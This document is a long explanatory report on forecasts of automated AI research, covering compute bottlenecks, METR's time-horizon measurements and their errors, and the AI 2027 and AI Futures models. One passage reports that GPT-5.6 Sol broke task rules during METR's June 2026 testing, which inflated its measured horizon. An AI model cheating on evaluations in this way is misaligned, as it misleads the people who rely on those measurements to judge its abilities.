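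Their estimate of σ was 2.58, well above the threshold of 1. When they instead assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training run, which get more expensive as those runs grow, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

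The data can't show which assumption is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That ratio determines how many near-frontier experiments a company could run, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the true number changed. The first estimate is also uncertain, since it dropped to 0.89, on the other side of the threshold, when they calculated compute prices differently.

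Davidson responds to the comparison with manufacturing in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Economists usually estimate ρ from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, but a software intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. Their data also cover increases in the number of workers, but not in how smart workers are or how fast they think. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would progress six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher.

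Davidson also thinks the speed limits implied by estimates of ρ from the wider economy are too low. Those estimates run from −1.2 to −0.15, which would limit progress to between 2 and 100 times its present speed. He finds any limit below 10 implausible, because unlimited expert labour could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every part of the software. He settles on a ρ between −0.2 and 0, but this is a judgement based on conversations with researchers, and no measurement rules out a limit of 5.

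His strongest reply is that if algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can also run twice as many experiments at a given level of ability on the same chips. Both inputs then grow with A, and in the Cobb–Douglas case the threshold for r falls from 2 back to 1. The reply fails if researchers need experiments near the size of the largest runs, since a company with a fixed stock of chips can't run more of those. Davidson points out that the world's capacity for near-frontier experiments shrank over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This evidence is less clear if Gundlach and colleagues are right that much of that progress came from the growth of the training runs themselves.

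Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that effective compute grows by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without new hardware, and thinks smaller bursts are more likely. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that software alone would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten years of progress.

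These disagreements are mostly about what happens after full automation. The early part of the curve matters more for reaching full automation by 2036, and in that part a tenfold uplift keeps three quarters of its Cobb–Douglas effect even at ρ = −0.4. Only a σ near zero would stop the feedback loop now. A σ that low is hard to reconcile with METR's finding at Anthropic, unless growth in research compute explains the finding.

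### Running the models without the loop

A small calculation illustrates how much sooner partial automation could bring full automation. It assumes that effective compute would grow by 1 OOM a year without help from AI, with half of that growth coming from algorithms, and that each OOM lets AI do another 15% of research tasks, roughly as in *GATE*. AI does 30% of the tasks at the start. The calculation runs in one-year steps, uses Tadepalli's limit on labour and weights labour and compute equally. In the last column, r is 1.

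| | No feedback | Feedback, ideas no harder to find | Feedback, ideas get harder to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks automated after 1 year | 45% | 49% | 49% |
| After 2 years | 60% | 75% | 66% |
| After 3 years | 75% | 100% | 85% |
| Full automation after | 4.7 years | 2.5 years | 3.6 years |

Partly automated research brings full automation forward by 2.2 years if ideas stay equally easy to find, and by 1.1 years if they get harder to find. Halving the background growth roughly doubles the time saved, because the wait for full automation is longer to begin with.

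The larger models follow the same pattern. In Davidson's 2023 simulation, background growth is slow and the loop saves seven years between 20% and full automation. With the same compute requirements, his median date for AGI is 2043, compared with 2053 in Cotra's 2020 report. Part of that difference comes from higher spending and from letting AI think for longer.

In the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, growth is faster and the feedback loop matters less. An earlier version mistakenly assumed that permanently doubling research effort would permanently double the rate of software progress. Correcting this, and lowering the speedup from AI that can't yet do all the coding, delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by about two years. Including compute for experiments added about another year. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reaches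 a similar date with fewer components. In that model, steeper diminishing returns and slower automation delay the date most, and the other inputs have modest effects.

A rough way to turn years into probability is to delay every run in Davidson's published distributions by the same amount.

| Delay | Full automation by the end of 2036, median requirement 10^36 FLOP | Same, median requirement 10^31 FLOP |
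|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 60% |
| 2 years | 27% | 54% |
| 4 years | 21% | 46% |
| 7 years | 11% | 28% |

(If full automation has not arrived by the end of 2026, each figure drops by up to five percentage points.)

Partly automated research saves seven years in Davidson's central run, where going from 20% to full automation takes five years. That step takes only about three years in his median simulation, so if the saving scales in proportion, it is about four years in a typical run and less in runs that finish early. Removing this speed-up would therefore lower the 2036 probability from 32% to about 21% with his original requirement, and from 60% to about 46% with the lower one. Both results are above 10%, so a lower estimate would need further reasons beyond doubting the speed-up.

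The loop has much less effect on the long tail of late arrivals. With the original requirement, the same four-year delay lowers the probability for 2036 by 11 percentage points but the probability for 2070 by only about four, from 80% to 76%. Many runs arrive late because the compute requirement is very high or growth stalls, and AI can't do much research for decades. The loop can only shorten the period after that. It might move such a run from 2070 to 2060, which doesn't change the probability for 2036.

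In the AI Futures Project's model, runs that reach a superhuman coder early also tend to have faster feedback. In 17% of all runs, improvements in research taste speed up later progress at least as strongly as in the model's earlier, more aggressive version. Among runs that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, the share is 35%. Some inputs strengthen the effect of automation both before and after that milestone, and the modellers assumed that systems that improve quickly at coding tend to improve quickly at research taste.

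## METR's measurements of the time horizon

Compute-based models rely on guesses about how much work AI could do at each level of effective compute, whereas METR measures that work directly. It tests AI agents, which are models running with software that lets them use tools and take many steps by themselves. An agent's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert takes to complete tasks at which the agent succeeds half the time.

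### How METR estimates a horizon

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks as quickly as they can. These professionals have about five years of experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the length is two hours. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses an expert's estimate or a test run, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

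Each agent then attempts every task several times, and a program scores the results. METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's successes and failures. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the task's length, α reflects the agent's ability, and β is how fast its success falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). When p is 80%, the left side is about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/β), or about 7 if β is 0.5.

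In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) describes the time horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an agent can replace with a 50% success rate. People often mistake it for the time an agent can work alone, but agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

A model that succeeds on 50% of tasks of a given length may still always solve some of them and never solve others. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours on METR's first set of tasks. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. Repeated attempts would therefore have helped with only about a third of those tasks.

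### Doubling times since 2019

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced the method in March 2025. Its 170 tasks took people between one second and 16 hours. METR wrote 66 short ones for the study and took the others from HCAST, a collection of software tasks, and RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the leading model, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. The horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024.

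In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

| Period | Doubling time, original suite (95% interval) | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 (95% interval) | Growth per year, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days (none given) | 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9× |
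| Since 2024 | 109 days (none given) | 89 days (none given) | 17× |

The two figures for the whole period agree partly because METR did not retest the models from before 2023 and reused their old estimates. For the period since 2023, where both suites have data, the new tasks cut the estimated doubling time by a fifth, or about five weeks. They also lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, although it did not set out to change the kind of task.

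### Readings in 2026 and the sixteen-hour ceiling

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper bound ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours | 1.8 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours | 2.3 |
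| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours | 3.4 |

METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than a model's time horizon to find where its success rate falls to 50%, and by 2026 it had few tasks that the best models could not do. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. METR called its measurement of Mythos "the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks" and now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

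With so few long tasks, small choices in the analysis matter more. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its regularisation, the part of the fit that discourages extreme curves. The correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 14.5 hours to about 12. (The table's readings up to Opus 4.5 date from before the correction.)

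Cheating can affect the measured horizon far more. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model broke the rules on some tasks. Metavert gives the model's horizon as about 11 hours if those runs count as failures, 71 hours if they are left out, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. The highest is 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to about 20 months of progress at the rate since 2023.

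METR responded with a new suite that includes much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), citing the technology publication The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

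That measurement is close to what the trend since 2023 predicted. Starting from Opus 4.5 in November 2025, a year of doubling every 131 days gives a horizon of 37 hours, while doubling every 196 days gives only 19. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls that in January she expected 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. The new task suite could have shifted the measured horizon, as the previous change of suite did for GPT-5, so the match is weaker evidence than it would be on unchanged tasks. But the measurement shows no sign of a slowdown in 2026.

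### Errors in the human times

The vertical axis of METR's chart depends on how long tasks take people, which METR knows much less precisely than how often agents succeed. A typical task has about four human attempts. Nguyen and Fithian report that for 29% of tasks, METR used an expert's estimate because it had no valid measurement. Of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five.

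METR also leaves out failed human attempts, because people often gave up for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. But if some people failed because a task was too hard, its recorded length is too short. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that including the failures raised horizons by 28–47%. If all the human times were off in the same direction by the typical difference between individuals, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

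The doubling time was far steadier, changing by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every time horizon but doesn't change the doubling time. Only an error that varies with task length can change the trend. ErnestScribbler could not test for one such error. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks would look too short, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

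METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

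Nearly half of the doublings between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 took place in that easy stretch, which might partly explain the fast growth since 2023, but later measurements suggest that it isn't the whole explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had a horizon of an hour, and Opus 4.5 reached 5.3 hours nine months later, a doubling every 113 days on tasks well above the flat region. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the growth is exponential. Their statistical models never use release dates, so the method does not force the points onto a line.

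Another objection is that developers train their models on the same sort of work that METR tests. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range of METR's original suite that then decided the leading models' scores, so solving one or two more could raise a model's horizon noticeably. It also points out that most of these tasks were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning exercises, and that OpenAI openly aimed to improve at both. If developers concentrate on skills that METR happens to measure, even without targeting the chart, horizons will grow faster than ability at other work.

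### Fifty percent and eighty percent reliability

In February 2026, before the correction, METR gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14.5 hours at 50% reliability and 63 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about 14. GPT-4's horizons were about 4 minutes at 50% and 37 seconds at 80%. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon doubled about every 135 days and the 80% horizon about every 160 days. METR describes the two trends as very similar and expects trends at higher reliability levels to be similar too.

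METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extending the February curve for Opus 4.6 to 99% gives a horizon of about nine seconds, which is implausibly short for a model that can write whole programs. The logistic curve summarizes the data reasonably well near the middle, but it is a poor guide to how often an agent fails at easy tasks.

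The harder an agent's work is to check, the more reliable a company needs the agent to be. An agent that succeeds half the time is already useful if a test can reject bad code automatically. But even an 80% success rate may be too low if an expert has to spend a day finding out whether a week's analysis is wrong.

### Cleanly scored tasks and ordinary work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with instructions that a stranger could follow and results that a program can score. *Against the METR graph*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, adds that the agents face few limits on resources and don't have to deal with other people or programs that have their own aims. Most jobs are less tidy and also depend on past conversations and familiarity with a company's code, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew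 the project might need much less time.

METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when people judged their work as a whole than when automatic tests checked it. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends in other kinds of task, including self-driving and computer use, though the horizons differed greatly in length. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

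The November 2026 update added tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR did rate newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But these ratings have no unit of time, and Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

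Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that six models, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

Ryan Greenblatt puts the difference at about a factor of 20 for software tasks whose results are easy to verify. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a much larger gap when it compares benchmark horizons with data that OpenAI and Google released on their internal use of AI. Naam calculates that the best models of September 2026 should have had a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. That is 133 times his central estimate of about 12 minutes for real work at OpenAI, and 177 times his estimate for Google. When he compares the same models on both sides, the ratios fall to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

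Naam derived the 26.7-hour figure from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index; METR did not measure it. It is far above the 80% horizon of 63 minutes that METR measured for Opus 4.6 in February. To grow from 63 minutes to 26.7 hours by September, the horizon would have had to double every 45 days. If it had doubled every 131 days, it would have reached about 3.2 hours. That is 16 times the OpenAI figure, a factor close to Greenblatt's.

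Measuring at 80% reliability instead of 50% also widens the gap between benchmark horizons and horizons on ordinary work if some real tasks are impossible for reasons unrelated to their length, such as a missing password. If 15% of real tasks were impossible for such reasons, the 50% horizon on the February curve for Opus 4.6 would fall by about half, and the 80% horizon would fall by a factor of 14. Naam's data leave little doubt that benchmark horizons are longer, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the reliability level and on which tasks employees hand over to AI.

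### How far the straight line goes

Steady doubling appears as a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis. METR's line is good evidence that AI has been improving exponentially at self-contained software tasks since 2019, and that the pace has been faster since 2023. A forecaster who uses it as evidence about research or the wider economy has to assume how long the time horizons for that work are, and how fast they grow, relative to those for METR's tasks.

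An error in METR's estimate of the time horizon's length matters surprisingly little. If the horizon on real work is shorter than METR's estimate but doubles just as often, it reaches every given length the same amount of time later.

| Real-work horizon is shorter by | Delay if horizons double every 131 days | Delay if horizons double every 196 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3× (possible error in human times) | 5 months | 8 months |
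| 20× (Greenblatt's factor) | 1.5 years | 2.3 years |
| 133× (Naam's largest gap for OpenAI) | 2.5 years | 3.8 years |

The growth rate of the time horizon matters much more than its current length. Even the 80% horizon of 12 minutes that Naam infers for OpenAI would reach a working year of 2,000 hours after 13.3 doublings. That would take about five years at 131 days per doubling and seven at 196, so it would happen before 2036 at either rate. If horizons on real work double only once a year, it would take until about 2040. Evidence that agents are improving slowly at ordinary work would therefore weaken the case for 2036 much more than evidence that today's agents are much worse at ordinary work than at benchmarks. Naam does find that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict, but this is only four months of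 data from one company.

The trend could also stop being exponential. METR found that an exponential fitted its data from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. It rejected an S-shaped curve because growth showed no sign of slowing. But the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, and METR notes that small differences in the data can then produce very different ceilings. Past measurements alone can't show whether growth will continue if its causes weaken, for example if training compute grows more slowly.

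## Forecasts built on time horizons: AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

To turn METR's trend into a date, a forecaster has to decide how long a time horizon AI would need to do all of a leading company's coding, then extend the trend to that length, with a doubling time that either stays constant or shrinks. This gives a date only for automated coding, so the forecaster then adds the time from there to automated research, and from automated research to AI that matches experts in every field.

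The AI Futures Project has built two models this way. The first supported *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. In that scenario, a leading company automates its coding in early 2027 and by the end of the year reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at virtually all mental work. The second, the AI Futures Model, replaced the first in December 2025.

### The April 2025 model

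In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a company would have a superhuman coder, a stricter milestone than the Automated Coder (AC). To reach this milestone, the company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many coding agents as it has research engineers, each working 30 times as fast as its best engineer.

The model starts in March 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% reliability. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about 1.5 months. Lifland's median was ten years, which allows for the differences between METR's tests and a company's real work. (Both figures are in working time, so a year is 2,000 hours.)

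Going from a horizon H to a required horizon R takes n = log₂(R/H) doublings. If the first doubling takes T months, the total time is

- n × T, if every doubling takes equally long (exponential growth)
- T × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1, if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before (superexponential growth)

The median for T was 4.5 months. Without any help from AI in research, that gives these dates:

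| Required horizon | Doublings | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months, December 2028 | 29 months, August 2027 |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months, April 2031 | 37 months, April 2028 |

Lifland assigned a 45% probability each to exponential and superexponential growth, and 10% to growth in which doublings get longer. The model then adds about four months for making the AI cheap and fast enough, and subtracts about one because companies have better systems in-house than they have released. It also assumes that progress speeds up as AI takes over research. Both forecasters got a median of 2027, with 80% ranges extending to 2039 for Lifland and 2033 for Jurkovic.

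Lifland put more weight on a second method. It starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research problems, and adds the time needed to close each remaining gap in ability, such as handling very large codebases or working without tests that show whether the code is right. Lifland's median estimates for these gaps added up to about 42 months at the 2024 pace of progress, and his median date was December 2028. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch thought the gaps were larger and got 2032.

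After allowing for factors outside the models, Jurkovic gave a median date of 2028, Lifland 2030 and FutureSearch 2033. The scenario was therefore faster than any of the three expected, although 2027 was among the most likely single years in the models. Several newspapers later compared the most likely year in the old forecast with a median from the new one, which made the forecast seem to have changed more than it had, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

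### A curve that reaches infinity

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, even infinitely many doublings take only a finite time. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the total is 4.5 / 0.1, or 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite at the end of 2028. The computational physicist who writes as titotal pointed out in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that this date depends on neither the starting horizon nor the required one. Even if AI started with a horizon of a nanosecond and needed one of a trillion years, the curve would reach it by then. One Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, a difference of nearly 36 doublings. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035.

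titotal accepts that a formula that eventually breaks down may still be a good approximation for a few years, but it would need supporting evidence, and METR's data were too sparse to provide any. titotal fitted two superexponential curves to the same points, each with three adjustable numbers, and they matched the past almost equally well. By 2030, one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Lifland and Jurkovic had fixed the shortening of successive doubling times at 10% in every superexponential run, instead of varying it across a range.

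The model also fitted the past badly. When titotal ran the model's equation for research speed-ups backwards, it implied that AI progress was 66% faster in early 2025 than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate of the speed-up from AI was 3–30%. A graph on the *AI 2027* website, which supporters used to check new AI systems against the forecast, did not come from the model.

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the scenario. He conceded the mistake about the graph and paid titotal a $500 bounty. He defended including unmeasured effects, arguing that leaving out an important effect also distorts a forecast. He added that the model's probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 was above 10% even without the assumption that doubling times shorten.

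By then Lifland had revised the model in response to another critic. The revision moved his median from August 2027 to February 2029, mainly because it handled diminishing returns to research better. It also made superexponential growth less likely at short horizons and more likely at long ones, and allowed doubling times to shorten at varying rates.

The underlying disagreement is about whether doublings of task length get easier to master as tasks get longer. Lifland and Jurkovic argued that a person needs fewer new skills to go from one-month to two-month projects than from one-day to two-day projects. titotal suspected the opposite for language models, because they learn from examples and have far fewer examples of year-long projects than of short ones.

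Another argument for superexponential growth is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so growth must eventually become faster than exponential. But METR measures how often an agent succeeds, not whether it succeeds more often than people. A superhuman agent that fails more often on longer tasks could therefore still have a finite horizon. The argument also concerns very long horizons, so it offers little guidance about the doublings between an hour and a month.

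The dispute matters less for 2036 than it did for 2027. Even if growth is exponential with a doubling time of 196 days (METR's figure for the whole period since 2019), the horizon would reach Lifland's ten years in December 2033.

### How the AI Futures Model uses the horizon

The earlier model extrapolated the time horizon over calendar time, adjusting for faster or slower research. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* uses the horizon only to estimate how much effective compute AC requires. It first simulates progress by human researchers alone to estimate the effective compute available at each date. It then matches those values to the horizons of AI models released on those dates, and extrapolates the relationship to the horizon that AC would need.

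Suppose the time horizon doubles every four months while effective compute grows tenfold a year. Each order of magnitude of effective compute then corresponds to three doublings. If that ratio stays constant, going from one hour to a working year takes 11 doublings, or 3.7 orders of magnitude. If growth in effective compute later halves, the same increase takes 7.3 years instead of 3.7. A simple extrapolation of METR's chart would not include this delay.

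With the requirement fixed, the model fits an S-shaped curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do. The curve reaches 100% at AC and matches the forecaster's estimate of how much AI speeds up coding today. For each task i, the labour available is

G_i = L_i + η_i × C_i

where L_i is human labour, C_i is the computing power that runs AI on the task, and η_i is how much work the AI gets out of that computing power. The model adds up the tasks with the same kind of formula as *GATE*, but with ρ at −2, so tasks substitute for each other even less. It then takes the square root of the total as a penalty for parallel work, so a hundred times as much coding labour counts as coders working ten times as fast.

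Faster coding lets researchers run more experiments if they have the computing power, though in the model ten times the computing power is worth only about 4.5 times as much. How much the company learns from each experiment depends on research taste. In Lifland's version, a researcher with better taste than 99.9% of colleagues learns 3.7 times as much from an experiment as the median researcher. AI's taste improves by a constant number of standard deviations with each tenfold increase in effective compute, and as it overtakes that of human researchers, the company uses the AI's judgement instead.

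A survey of twelve people gave the formula for research taste some support within the human range, but applying it beyond that range is a bold extrapolation. It implies that an AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher would choose experiments about 50 times as valuable. METR's Thomas Kwa, commenting on the model, had no idea whether that was realistic.

The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) arrives when AI's research taste matches that of the best human researcher. An AI qualifies as Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) if it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given three months to prepare and a large technology company's resources. For this milestone, the forecasting model converts research skill into general skill.

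With Lifland's median inputs, the old model put a superhuman coder in January 2027 and the new one put it in December 2031. About three of the five years come from correcting the model's research feedback loop and including compute for experiments. Updated inputs, mostly for the growth of the horizon, added another year, and slower projected growth in the leading company's staff and computing power added the fifth. New evidence about AI mattered less than the corrections to the model. If such corrections can move the date by about three years, the range from varying the inputs of any one version is too narrow.

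### Sensitivity to the shape and the endpoint

Superexponential growth remained the main source of disagreement. METR reports that Kwa found that changing how quickly doublings shorten or lengthen could move the AC date from 2028 to 2049. In December 2025, with the default settings, making each doubling 1% shorter than the last put AC in January 2040.

Kokotajlo's version forecast AC in 2029, or in 2034 with a purely exponential trend and his other inputs unchanged. With exponential growth and a doubling time of about four months, close to the recent rate, the date was 2030. The horizon had grown faster since 2024, which could have been a sign of superexponential growth. Kokotajlo doubted this because scores on other benchmarks had also been rising faster. He thought the more likely cause was the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, which companies could not sustain at the same pace.

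Forecasters disagree even more about the horizon AC requires. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median was one year at 80% reliability and Lifland's was 125 years. In a comment for the AI Futures Project, Lifland explained that he expects AC to need higher reliability and to handle longer tasks, partly because he and Kokotajlo count time differently when many people work on a task in parallel. Yet raising the requirement from one year to 125 moved the forecast for AC only from October 2028 to December 2029. The seven extra doublings took 14 months, compared with 31 months at a constant 4.5 months each. Later doublings are faster in the model because each is easier than the last and because AI is speeding up research by then.

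This makes the requirement look less important than it is. If doubling times do not shorten and AI helps less with research, the 125-fold difference adds the full 31 months, and more if growth in compute slows. A horizon of several years is also hard to interpret. Kwa asked whether an AI with a three-year horizon could take over a three-year project with as much feedback from a manager as a person would get, or whether it would need less.

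Kwa's simpler model avoids the problem because it doesn't use time horizons. It forecasts 99% automation of AI research in late 2032. Kwa assumed that AI could do 25–50% of AI research tasks in January 2026 and that this share approaches 100% along an S-curve. After experimenting with this and similar models, Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. Kwa built the model in about 15 hours and calls its inputs educated guesses, so its agreement with the larger model only modestly supports either one.

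### The April 2026 revision and the grading of AI 2027

In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project attributed the changes partly to METR's new measurements, which led Kokotajlo to shorten his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to shorten his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut his required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Both forecasters' medians for TED-AI shifted about a year and a half earlier.

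*AI 2027* contained many predictions for 2025, which gave the forecasters another way to check their dates. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared these predictions with events and found that progress on the measurable ones had been about 65% as fast as predicted. By July, with more data, they had raised their estimate to about 75%.

| Measure | *AI 2027* prediction | What happened |
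|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, against a typical model run as fast as the scenario | — | 1.04 times the predicted pace |
| 80% time horizon, against the mistaken graph | — | 0.66 times the predicted pace |

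Anyone who judged the time-horizon forecast by the faulty graph would conclude that AI was progressing a third more slowly than expected, though it was keeping up with the model's own fast runs. Lifland and Kokotajlo also found that AI was speeding up software research less than they had predicted, mostly because they had since lowered their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025. Their best guess was that no company had done a much larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025.

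At 65% of the scenario's pace, its one-year transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the forecasters put the transition between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The method assumes that events will follow the scenario's path at a different speed, so it provides little evidence about whether AI will get stuck at a stage that the scenario passed through easily, as someone who doubts TAI by 2036 would expect.

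### Coding uplift and revenue as anchors

By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wanted an alternative to the time horizon, and their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added two other ways to estimate the effective compute that AC requires. The three forecasters prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a leading company's software engineers.

A simple version of this method needs three numbers. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the forecasters extrapolate uplift minus one and assume that it grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median values were an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at AC. Uplift minus one then has to rise from 1 to 19:

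- Doublings needed: log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 4.25
- Time needed: 4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, AC arrives in May 2028. Other values give these dates:

| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift at AC | Arrival of AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | 10 months | 20 | Early 2030 |
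| 1.04 | 10 months | 20 | January 2034 |

The uplift of 32 is the full model's median at AC, 4 is the average that Anthropic's staff reported in April 2026, and 1.04 is the low end of METR's estimate from a study of programmers. METR thinks its estimate is too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

The doubling time comes mostly from the Anthropic surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus one therefore grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the last survey, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose five months out of respect for researchers who thought growth was slower. The doubling time is still right if staff always overstate uplift minus one by the same factor, but it is too short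 if they came to overstate it more over those seven months.

In the full model, a forecaster enters today's uplift and its growth rate, and the program calculates how much effective compute AC requires. Slower growth in computing power can then delay AC, and automated research can bring it forward. This version also relies much less on superexponential growth, because reaching an uplift of 20 takes only a few doublings, while reaching a horizon of years takes many.

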